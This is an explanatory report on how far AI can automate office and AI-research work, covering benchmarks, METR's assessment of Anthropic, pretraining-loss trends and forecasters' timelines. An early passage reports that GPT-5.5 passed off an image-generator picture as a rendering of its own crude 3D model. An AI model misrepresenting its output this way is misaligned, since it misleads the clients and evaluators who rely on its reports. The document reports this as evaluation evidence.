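File formats cause many failures. In GDPval, more than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting errors. Prompting the model to check its work eliminated the squares, cut the PowerPoint figure to 64% and raised its score by five percentage points. The Remote Labor Index is harder because it includes 3D models, audio and video, which the AI has to open and edit in specialised programs. Models are also getting better at using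 software. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Someone also has to check the work. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that was supposedly a view of its 3D model. It had made the picture with an image generator, and the model was crude and misshapen. Only someone who opened the model would have noticed. An AI judge tested by the Center for AI Safety passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. High scores from AI judges may therefore be a poor guide to whether a client would pay.

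How much human work an AI saves depends on both its success rate and the time needed for checking. Take a task that lasts seven hours, and suppose a professional spends one hour checking the AI's version and redoes the whole task if it isn't good enough:

- If the AI succeeds 71% of the time, the professional spends 1 + 0.29 × 7 hours, or about 3 hours per task.
- If it succeeds 16% of the time, the professional spends 1 + 0.84 × 7 hours, or about 6.9 hours.

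In the first case the AI saves more than half of the professional's time, even though it always works under supervision, while in the second it is almost useless. AI's effect on jobs can therefore grow suddenly once its success rate is high enough to make checking its work worthwhile.

The example, like the scores, treats all failures as equally serious, even though an ugly slide wastes a few minutes and a wrong dose can kill someone. For the same task, a hospital might reject an AI that is right 95% of the time, particularly if its mistakes were hard to spot, while an advertising agency might accept one that is right 70% of the time.

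### Reliability over many steps

Office work often involves many steps, and a small error rate at each step can add up to a large one overall. Suppose an AI processes an insurance claim in 20 steps and gets each one right 95% of the time. If mistakes are independent and any one spoils the result, the chance of processing the claim correctly is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. To get 95% of claims right, the AI would need to get each step right about 99.7% of the time.

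This arithmetic no longer holds if the AI can notice and correct its mistakes. If it catches and fixes four out of five before they affect anything else, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance of a correct claim rises to 82%. Programmers can set up such checks fairly easily, because a test fails immediately when the code is wrong. Mistakes are much harder to catch in a letter that misjudges what a client wants, since nobody may notice until the client complains.

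A second AI can check the first one's work, but it may make the same mistakes. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* examined how agents apply company policies. When models from two different laboratories failed the same task, they shared at least one error 71% of the time, compared with a baseline of 30%. If the checker in the insurance example caught only 30% of the mistakes, the chance of a correct claim would be 49%.

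Mistakes can also cluster in certain kinds of work. Suppose an AI handles ordinary claims perfectly but always fails on claims from abroad. It could average 95% accuracy per step and still complete far more than 36% of claims. Its employer would only need to send the foreign claims to a person.

Accumulating errors don't explain the results on freelance projects either. If they did, AI would do worse on projects that take people longer, but the Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed flat or even rose slightly with length. Current AI still fails at transcribing music, which a professional can do quickly, yet it can make some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. METR's time horizons assume that longer tasks are harder. That assumption works well for software but not for these projects, so the time horizons can't be used to forecast when AI will be able to complete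 most freelance work, however long the trend continues.

### What tests of office work leave out

A perfect score on all of these tests would still not mean that AI could replace office workers. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), from Epoch, reviews GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third test. The researchers expect higher scores to go along with more useful AI, but they consider the tasks too self-contained to show that AI can do all the work of a profession.

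GDPval deliberately leaves out work that depends on talking to other people, unwritten knowledge, private data or a company's own software. Scale AI chose freelance work partly because it comes with a clear brief and a price, but those features also make freelance work unusually easy to hand to a stranger. An accountant who has worked for a family business for ten years knows which partner worries about debt and which receipts tend to go missing, and the client may be paying for that knowledge as much as for the tax return.

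Someone also has to take responsibility for the work. An engineer who approves a bridge design can lose their licence or be sued if the bridge fails, and a client may want a person in that position even when the AI's calculations are better. But a legal requirement for a human signature might save few jobs besides that engineer's, because one engineer could approve designs that previously took ten people to prepare.

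*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) is much more favourable to current AI than Epoch's test results are. Mollick calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, defining AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. He finds that its weaknesses are no longer simple errors. But he points out that his definition excludes most jobs, because using a computer is only one of the many tasks they involve.

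### Robots and physical work

Forecasts that AI will replace nearly all jobs assume that machines will also be able to cook, clean, build and care for people. None of the scores above measures progress towards that, and an AI that can plan a kitchen renovation may be unable to do the physical work.

Connecting a general AI model to a robot is still experimental. *OpenAI's research starts compounding on itself* (Linford, September 2026) reported that independent evaluators had given GPT-6 Astra control of a robot arm. Operating one arm in a test is far from doing a plumber's job, which involves a different house every day, cramped spaces and pipes that aren't where the plans show them.

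Specialised machines have transformed physical work without removing people from it. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, notes that if everyone stopped doing farm work, the combine harvesters would stand idle and people would starve. She says output in every other major sector would also fall to zero without people. She therefore sets a very modest first milestone for a sector, which is that machines could produce anything at all there without human help.

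Companies also have to build robots, whereas they can copy software in seconds. Even the million robots a month in *AI 2027* would be only 12 million a year. If each robot worked around the clock and did the work of four people, a year's production could replace about 50 million workers, less than 2% of the more than three billion in the world. To replace most physical labour by 2030, production would therefore have to grow many times larger within a year or so, even if robots could already do the work.

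## Is AI speeding up AI research?

The shortest timelines assume that AI progress will speed up as AI does more of the AI research. In *AI 2027*, this is how OpenBrain gets from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher in six months. Without this speedup, AI would not reach an 80% success rate on year-long software tasks until mid-2029, even if the time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months. A forecast that AI could do all white-collar work by the end of 2027 therefore usually depends on progress speeding up before then.

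### How the feedback works

AI researchers think of ways to improve a model, write the code, run experiments and interpret the results. AI now helps with all of these tasks. If it speeds up the research, better models arrive sooner and speed it up further.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI that designs and develops its own successor without people. Anthropic has not reached that point and doesn't consider it inevitable. Other people use the term whenever AI contributes to AI research, however weak the feedback. For that reason, two METR researchers (2026) who co-wrote a paper on its economics avoid it as a technical term and ask how strong the feedback is instead.

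Whether AI improvements come faster and faster depends on how much each one speeds up research and how much harder the next one is to find. Suppose the first improvement takes a year, and each later one takes twice as much work as the one before because researchers have used up the easy ideas. If each improvement makes research three times as fast, the next two take 8 months and about 5 months. If each makes it only 1.5 times as fast, they take 16 months and about 21 months. AI speeds up research in both cases, but a 1.5-fold speedup is too small to offset the doubling of work.

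Experiments can also slow research down. They need expensive chips, and a three-week training run takes just as long even if an AI wrote the code in a minute.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on the current speedup comes from METR, which published an assessment of Anthropic on November 5, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free.

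METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so progress on vague office assignments may not have sped up by the same amount.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

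Part of the acceleration could also be a single jump. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's chart and shows that the data also fit a sudden rise with Anthropic's Mythos model, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. That is still a substantial acceleration, but a one-off jump is less useful for predicting next year's progress.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

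Outsiders can't check that guess. METR disclosed that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said rival developers could use the details to speed up their own work. METR's researchers saw the evidence, but much of it had several plausible interpretations, and both they and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it.

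Anthropic has similarly warned investors, in a stock market filing quoted in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra, who had no part in METR's assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

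### Why a 1.7-fold speedup is so large

From METR's figures, Lifland and colleagues estimate that progress at Anthropic is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Two simple calculations give this number. If speedups multiply, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or 1.74. If they add, 80% of the benchmark estimate's 0.9 gain over the old pace is 0.72, for a total speedup of 1.72.

The result depends on its inputs. With METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 and the same 80% share, AI's contribution would be between 1.2-fold and 2.4-fold. If AI caused only half of a twofold acceleration, its contribution would be 1.4-fold.

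To speed up overall AI progress 1.7-fold, staff must become much more than 1.7 times as productive. Progress comes both from training models with more computing power and from better algorithms. Researchers mainly contribute the algorithms, and they also need computing power for the experiments that help find them. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so that making staff four times as productive only doubles the rate at which they improve algorithms.

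If algorithms account for half of overall progress, the calculation is:

overall speedup = 0.5 + 0.5 × *u*^*a*

Here *u* is how many times as productive the staff become, and *a* is the weight of labour in research. Cotra's assumption corresponds to *a* = 0.5. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes an Anthropic estimate that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain the company was then observing, or about 40-fold, which corresponds to *a* = 0.3. The article's own guess is that a fivefold gain would be enough.

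| Productivity of staff | Overall progress if *a* = 0.5 | Overall progress if *a* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 1.15 times | 1.09 times |
| 4 times | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 8 times | 1.9 times | 1.4 times |
| 12 times | 2.2 times | 1.6 times |
| 40 times | 3.7 times | 2.0 times |

A 1.7-fold gain in staff productivity would therefore speed up progress by only 9–15%. For progress to speed up 1.7-fold, AI would have to make staff about six times as productive on Cotra's assumption and more than 18 times as productive on Anthropic's.

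Cotra says Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly 12-fold gain. That would be roughly consistent with METR's estimate on either assumption, but such reports tend to be too high. In a survey by METR (2026), people said AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. For example, someone might build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week but hardly use it.

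The amount of code is also a poor measure. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates that this means researchers' output more than doubled if the code is as good as before, though some colleagues disagree. Merely doubling output would not explain a 1.7-fold speedup on any of these assumptions. Either AI helps with much more than coding, its help has grown a lot since June, or the 1.7 figure is too high.

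### Can AI choose the right experiments?

If experiments are the main constraint, progress depends partly on how much researchers learn from each one. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured AI's "experimental research taste", meaning how well it designs experiments and interprets the results.

Jaffe and Sherburn created eight open-ended research tasks, such as choosing the data for training a language model. In each task, an AI or a human expert proposed experiments, and a separate AI wrote and ran the code, so programming skill made little difference. Each AI or expert had 40 hours on one high-end chip. The researchers recruited 24 experts and compared each AI with the best human attempt on each task.

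Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as these experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It could use about 17 hours of computing to match a result that took an expert 40 hours. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. Efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

That looks like strong evidence for the feedback, because an AI that needs half as much computing for each finding is nearly as useful as a second set of chips. But Jaffe and Sherburn found no acceleration when they compared only the models' final scores, ignoring how much computing the models used. Relative to the experts' scores, these doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Recent models reach a good answer much sooner, but the best answer they can find has kept improving at the same pace as before.

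The models' ideas were also unoriginal and mostly combined known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the solutions, and it found none with a component that was new to the research literature. The experts also mostly combined known methods, and none of their solutions had a new component either. The study therefore doesn't show that AI is less inventive than people, but it leaves open whether AI could supply new ideas once the known ones run out.

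Real research is messier than these tasks, each of which came with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, two models became roughly half as efficient, although with so few tasks this could be chance. The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, while the best experts measured how much results varied and ignored gains smaller than that variation.

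When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Project's model, the estimated chance that better experimental choices alone could make progress keep accelerating rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that research on thousands of chips improves as quickly as work on small tasks that use one.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

The evidence from Anthropic is more convincing if other companies are also speeding up. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures on how OpenAI's models had improved in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that the figures would help competitors but that the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

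OpenAI tested its models on code from its own software that it had kept out of their training. It measured log-perplexity, also called loss, which is lower when a model predicts better. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives the loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the correct next piece of text a probability of 37% would have a loss of about 0.99, and one that always gave it 47% would have a loss of about 0.76.

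Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as companies use more computing power and data, would have suggested a slowdown. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, points out that, at the very least, the data contradict the belief that pretraining has stopped producing gains.

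Nobody knows how much practical ability a given fall in loss represents, so a loss that falls seven times faster doesn't mean that AI became useful seven times as quickly. The new trend also covers only about nine months, and one good generation of models can cause a large drop by itself. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the loss fell by 0.08, as much as it falls in six months at the new pace.

The record also can't show why the loss fell. AI or people may have found better training methods, or OpenAI may have used more computing power. The record supports METR's finding that progress has accelerated, but not the guess that AI caused 80% of it.

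Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Reaching that from 0.76 would take five or six months at the pace of 2026 and about three years at the earlier pace. He also thinks AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it has in mathematics. The comparison with mathematics is reasonable, because researchers can measure whether a new training method lowers the loss, which makes an improvement easier to verify than most office work. But a computer can check a proof quickly, while testing a training method at full scale can take weeks on very expensive hardware.

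### Will the acceleration continue?

The speedup has already exceeded what most forecasters expected. In the AI Futures Project's most aggressive forecast, made less than three months before METR's assessment, the probability of a speedup of 1.7 times or more by November 2026 was below 4%. Lifland and colleagues calculate that progress on this measure is now five months ahead of *AI 2027*, and METR's assessment was their main reason for expecting a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

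METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This would be a strong argument if others could examine the analysis of bottlenecks, but Anthropic redacted it.

The likely source of the speedup also makes continued acceleration more likely. METR concluded that the speedup doesn't come from faster growth in training compute. If that's right, it probably comes largely from better algorithms, which AI can improve much faster than anyone can build data centres. Cotra estimates that algorithms would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before to double overall progress, which implies that algorithms account for between half and two-thirds of progress. If the share is two-thirds, a given gain in staff productivity would speed up progress more than the table above suggests.

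But researchers also need computing power to test new algorithms. If AI proposes ten times as many promising ideas and the company can test only twice as many, testing most of them will be delayed. Acceleration would then depend on AI getting better at choosing which ideas to test, which is why the trend in TasteVal matters.

Progress could also slow as the remaining problems get harder. Cotra explains that faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. The human workforce can't grow fast enough to compensate, so AI has to keep raising researchers' productivity just to maintain the new pace. With a constant 12-fold gain in productivity, progress would eventually be not much faster than before AI. The METR economists add that shortages of data or of computing power for running models could also end an acceleration. They don't find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, and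 they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Growth models suggest that if AI can do only cognitive work, physical tasks will increasingly limit the pace of research, even as software improves. If physical steps take up a fifth of a project's time, the project would be only five times as fast even if AI did everything else instantly. This limit matters a great deal in drug development, where patients have to take a medicine for months before anyone knows whether it works.

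The need for physical work slows AI research less at first, because AI companies can run experiments in the data centres they already have. It becomes a serious limit when progress requires many more chips, since people still have to build the factories and power plants. By speeding up AI research, AI could therefore become able to do most office work before physical tasks slow progress, while robotics and the automation of jobs such as plumbing and nursing remain years behind.

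## When do AI forecasters expect superhuman AI, and how good is their record?

Since October 2026, several prominent forecasters have said that AI will probably outperform people at nearly all intellectual work by 2030, and some expect it in 2027 or 2028. In the best-known survey of AI researchers, from 2023, the median date for machines that beat people at every task was 2047. Part of the gap is due to the survey's age. But forecasters also define superhuman AI differently, and the survey's answers changed by decades depending on how the question was worded.

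### The current range

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project. On November 10, 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027. A company with a SAR would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the SAR. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which could automate all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028.

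Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction but not the odds, and in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) he puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. A TED-AI would also be better than people at AI research, so his view of SAR implies an even lower chance of TED-AI in 2027. He adds that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Nextgov/FCW reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* (November 2026).

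Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has repeatedly shortened his forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. According to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report, he said in April that AGI was very likely within five years, in June that it was three to five years away, and in October that it was two to three. The October estimate means late 2028 to late 2029, which is earlier than the 2030 to 2035 range implied by his 2025 estimate of five to ten years. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) nevertheless treats the October figure as the near end of that older range.

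Hassabis's definition of AGI is demanding. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that he proposed an "Einstein Test" for it. AI could take over much office work without passing that test.

Sarma and colleagues report that forecasters on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events, once expected AGI in about 50 years and now expect it about five years after 2025. Their forecasts have shortened this much even on questions that require some robotics.

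| Forecaster | Made in | What arrives | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | SAR | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | SAR | Less than 50% chance in 2027 |
| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AI with all human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
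| Patel, as reported by Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Metaculus, as reported by Sarma and colleagues | By early 2026 | AGI, in several versions | About 2030 |
| Grace and colleagues' survey | 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 (median) |
| Grace and colleagues' survey | 2023 | Machines able to do every occupation | 2116 (median) |

### How the AI Futures Project arrived at 2027

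Lifland and colleagues estimated the date of SAR in six ways. Five are simple calculations, and one uses the group's full model.

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent pace of AI progress in a straight line until AI's research taste is good enough | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how productive AI makes staff, by their own account | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the rise in how much of Anthropic's research work is automated | Late 2027 |
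| Extend the growth in how much each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index adds to productivity | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only the runs that match METR's findings | February 2027 |

Extending the trend in research taste gives a date in 2027 even if progress never accelerates again, because the recent pace is well above the historical one. The method based on staff reports gives the latest date. Lifland and colleagues think this date could be too early, because staff may exaggerate their gains, or too late, because productivity may grow faster than exponentially.

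Davidson's model gives superintelligence in about a year, but only if better software can keep progress accelerating without many more chips. Cotra reached a similar figure by assuming that the current acceleration compounds, an extrapolation she calls naive.

The February 2027 date for SAR comes from the AI Futures Model, which simulates many possible futures, each with different values for uncertain quantities such as how much experiments limit research. Lifland and colleagues kept only the futures in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026, the speedup they inferred from METR's assessment of Anthropic. In those futures, the median date of SAR was February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026, the median moved later, because futures that fit both numbers accelerate more slowly than most of those that fit only the November one.

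This filtering leaves a small and unusual set of futures, since the group had considered a speedup that large very unlikely. When a model gives such a low probability to something that then happens, it probably contains an error, which could also affect its next predictions. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error but reached no strong conclusion. The February date therefore deserves less weight than the simpler estimates.

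The simpler estimates agree fairly well, but most of them use information about one company, Anthropic. If its staff overestimate how much AI helps them, several of the dates are too early. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that the staff do overestimate this. His earlier explainer, which largely endorsed METR's findings, used a sevenfold gain in researchers' speed. He then calculated that with a gain that large, Anthropic should be willing to lose 98% of its researchers rather than give up its best AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was 40% of headcount, which Tadepalli calculates implies a gain of only about 1.3-fold.

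The OpenAI figure is too low as a measure of AI's total help, because the researchers compared the newest AI with GPT-5.2, an older model that was already useful. Tadepalli also expects the true gain to be higher than 1.3-fold. But he objects that more productive researchers need more computing power for experiments, so Anthropic has probably expanded that too. Doubling it relative to its usual growth would by itself speed up progress 1.24-fold. If he is right, less of the acceleration comes from AI, and the acceleration is less likely to keep compounding.

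### From AI research to all office work

The TED-AI estimate matters more for job forecasts than the SAR estimate. For TED-AI to arrive before 2028, the step from SAR to TED-AI would have to take less than a year, and perhaps only a few months. An AI that excels at AI research would have to become an excellent tax lawyer, hospital administrator and fundraiser in that time.

Tadepalli points out that METR's assessment doesn't apply to this step, since METR studied only AI research. People who expect superhuman AI much later often accept that AI will automate AI research, but they doubt that it can quickly collect the data it needs to master everything else. An AI researcher can find out within days whether a new training method worked on a small model, but it takes longer to find out whether a reorganised hospital treats its patients better.

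The group has become more cautious about this step in some ways. In August, Lifland and colleagues changed their model to include the time needed to train a new AI after each software improvement, which made very fast progress less likely. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, also allowed a 25% chance that unknown delays would keep TED-AI at least six months behind the Automated Coder, the group's milestone for software engineering. But he shortened the slowest cases, because AI might speed up chip design and production.

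All of these dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Macroscopic Ventures commissioned a panel of forecasters, who gave a 19% chance that governments or companies would delay TED-AI by a year or more. In *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, Oscar estimates that including their answers makes the AI Futures Project's median date for TED-AI seven to nine months later. His estimate assumes that a slowdown is equally likely whenever TED-AI would otherwise arrive. That may be wrong, since an early arrival would leave governments less time to act but might also frighten them more.

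### Nineteen months of revisions

The AI Futures Project has published enough dates to show how its forecasters' views change. The table gives the median dates of Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecasts are usually the earliest in the group, and Eli Lifland, whose forecasts are usually later.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | See text | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
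| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

The April 2025 dates accompanied *AI 2027* and used slightly different milestones. Lifland's date was for a superhuman coder, which is a little more demanding than the Automated Coder, and Kokotajlo's was for an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI improves itself extremely quickly. Scott Alexander explained in *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing. The group kept 2027 partly because it was still his most likely year and partly because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

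In December 2025 the group published a new model with later dates, mainly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before it could fully automate coding. Eleven months later, the group moved its dates earlier after learning that AI was speeding up research much more than the model had predicted.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons for the April 2026 revision. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a four-month doubling time, lowering this requirement alone makes the date about six months earlier, which accounts for a good part of the revision.

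By August the group had two more ways to estimate the date of the Automated Coder. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, the group's favourite, extrapolates how much faster AI makes programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers at AI companies twice as fast, that the gain (the speedup minus one) was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. On those estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

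The group also considered other inputs, which give very different dates. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speedup in April, and one estimate of the doubling time was 3.5 months. Those numbers put the arrival of the Automated Coder around May 2027. METR had measured a speedup as small as 1.04-fold, though it thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04 with a doubling time of five months gives a date of spring 2030. The method is therefore uncertain by about three years, even if growth stays exponential.

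All three methods gave Kokotajlo almost the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the inputs by judgement. The group says its members may have subconsciously picked numbers that fit their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first.

Lifland changed his mind the most in November. In August he thought the Automated Coder was as likely to arrive after January 2030 as before. Less than three months later, he thought that SAR, a harder milestone, would probably arrive in 2027. He may be right, but his forecast moved by more than two years in one autumn and could move back. Someone planning a retraining programme should expect further large revisions.

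A forecaster who had fully taken in the evidence would revise dates in both directions about equally often. This group moved its dates later once, then earlier three times in a row. Three revisions are too few to prove that the group reacts too slowly, but Mowshowitz complained that forecasters in general do. Many of November's revisions looked to him like people catching up on evidence they should have used months before.

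### Two survey questions, 69 years apart

Surveys of AI researchers include thousands of people but are limited because they ask each person only a few short questions. In Grace and colleagues' survey, the median date by which machines could do every task was 2047, but the median for every occupation was 2116, even though a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job.

The surrounding questions may explain part of the gap. Before the researchers forecast full automation, they considered particular occupations, such as truck driver and surgeon, and then one they expected to be among the last automated. Someone who has just been thinking about priests or judges is likely to give a late date for "all occupations". A question about tasks brings to mind work such as translating a page or folding laundry, which seems easier to automate. Only the question about tasks included the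 assumption that science would continue without major disruption.

People may also judge a whole job to be harder to automate than all of its tasks taken separately. A hotel receptionist checks in guests, answers the phone and deals with complaints. A researcher might expect machines to manage each of these by 2040 but still find it hard to imagine a hotel with nobody at the desk. The reason could be a real difficulty, such as noticing which guest needs help first, or a belief that guests would object, which the survey asked respondents to ignore.

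Sarma and colleagues report that a question's framing can shift the median forecast for an event by 10 to 15 years, even when the event's definition stays the same. Forecasts also change over time. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which AI could do every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, and the date for every occupation moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116.

Neither date is a good input for a job forecast. Both mark when AI will be able to do the last and hardest task or occupation, but AI can start displacing workers as soon as it does common tasks well. A critic who cites 2116 to dismiss a forecast that entry-level office jobs will be lost by 2030 is using the wrong threshold. There is also wide uncertainty around the median. The same researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would beat people at every task by 2027, so even in 2023 they did not consider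 a timeline like that of *AI 2027* absurd.

Their median is probably too late, since the survey predates the reasoning models that sped up progress in 2024. In a later survey, from December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. But OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, in September 2026.

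### Forecasts that were too slow

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares forecasts, including those from that survey, with the progress of the past 18 months. He also draws on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects forecasts from AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events. Todd joined the panel in August 2025.

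| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
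| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Superforecasters may do well in politics partly because they assume the status quo will last, which it usually does, but that assumption works badly for a technology that improves every few months.

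Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores grow. If an AI's score doubles from 2% to 4%, a similar improvement from 10% would take it to 20%, not 12%.

An older forecast by Ajeya Cotra was too slow for a different reason. In 2020 she estimated how much computing power AI might need to transform the economy, and used that to predict when it would happen. Her median was around 2050. In a retrospective quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Scott Alexander found that she had predicted spending and the price of computing quite well. Her forecast was too slow because she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when they improved by about 200%.

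### Forecasts that were too fast

The opposite mistake, expecting human-level AI too early, is much older. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists a 1965 forecast by Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Such lists include only failures, so they can't show how often forecasters are too optimistic, but they do show that eminent researchers can be wrong about human-level AI by half a century.

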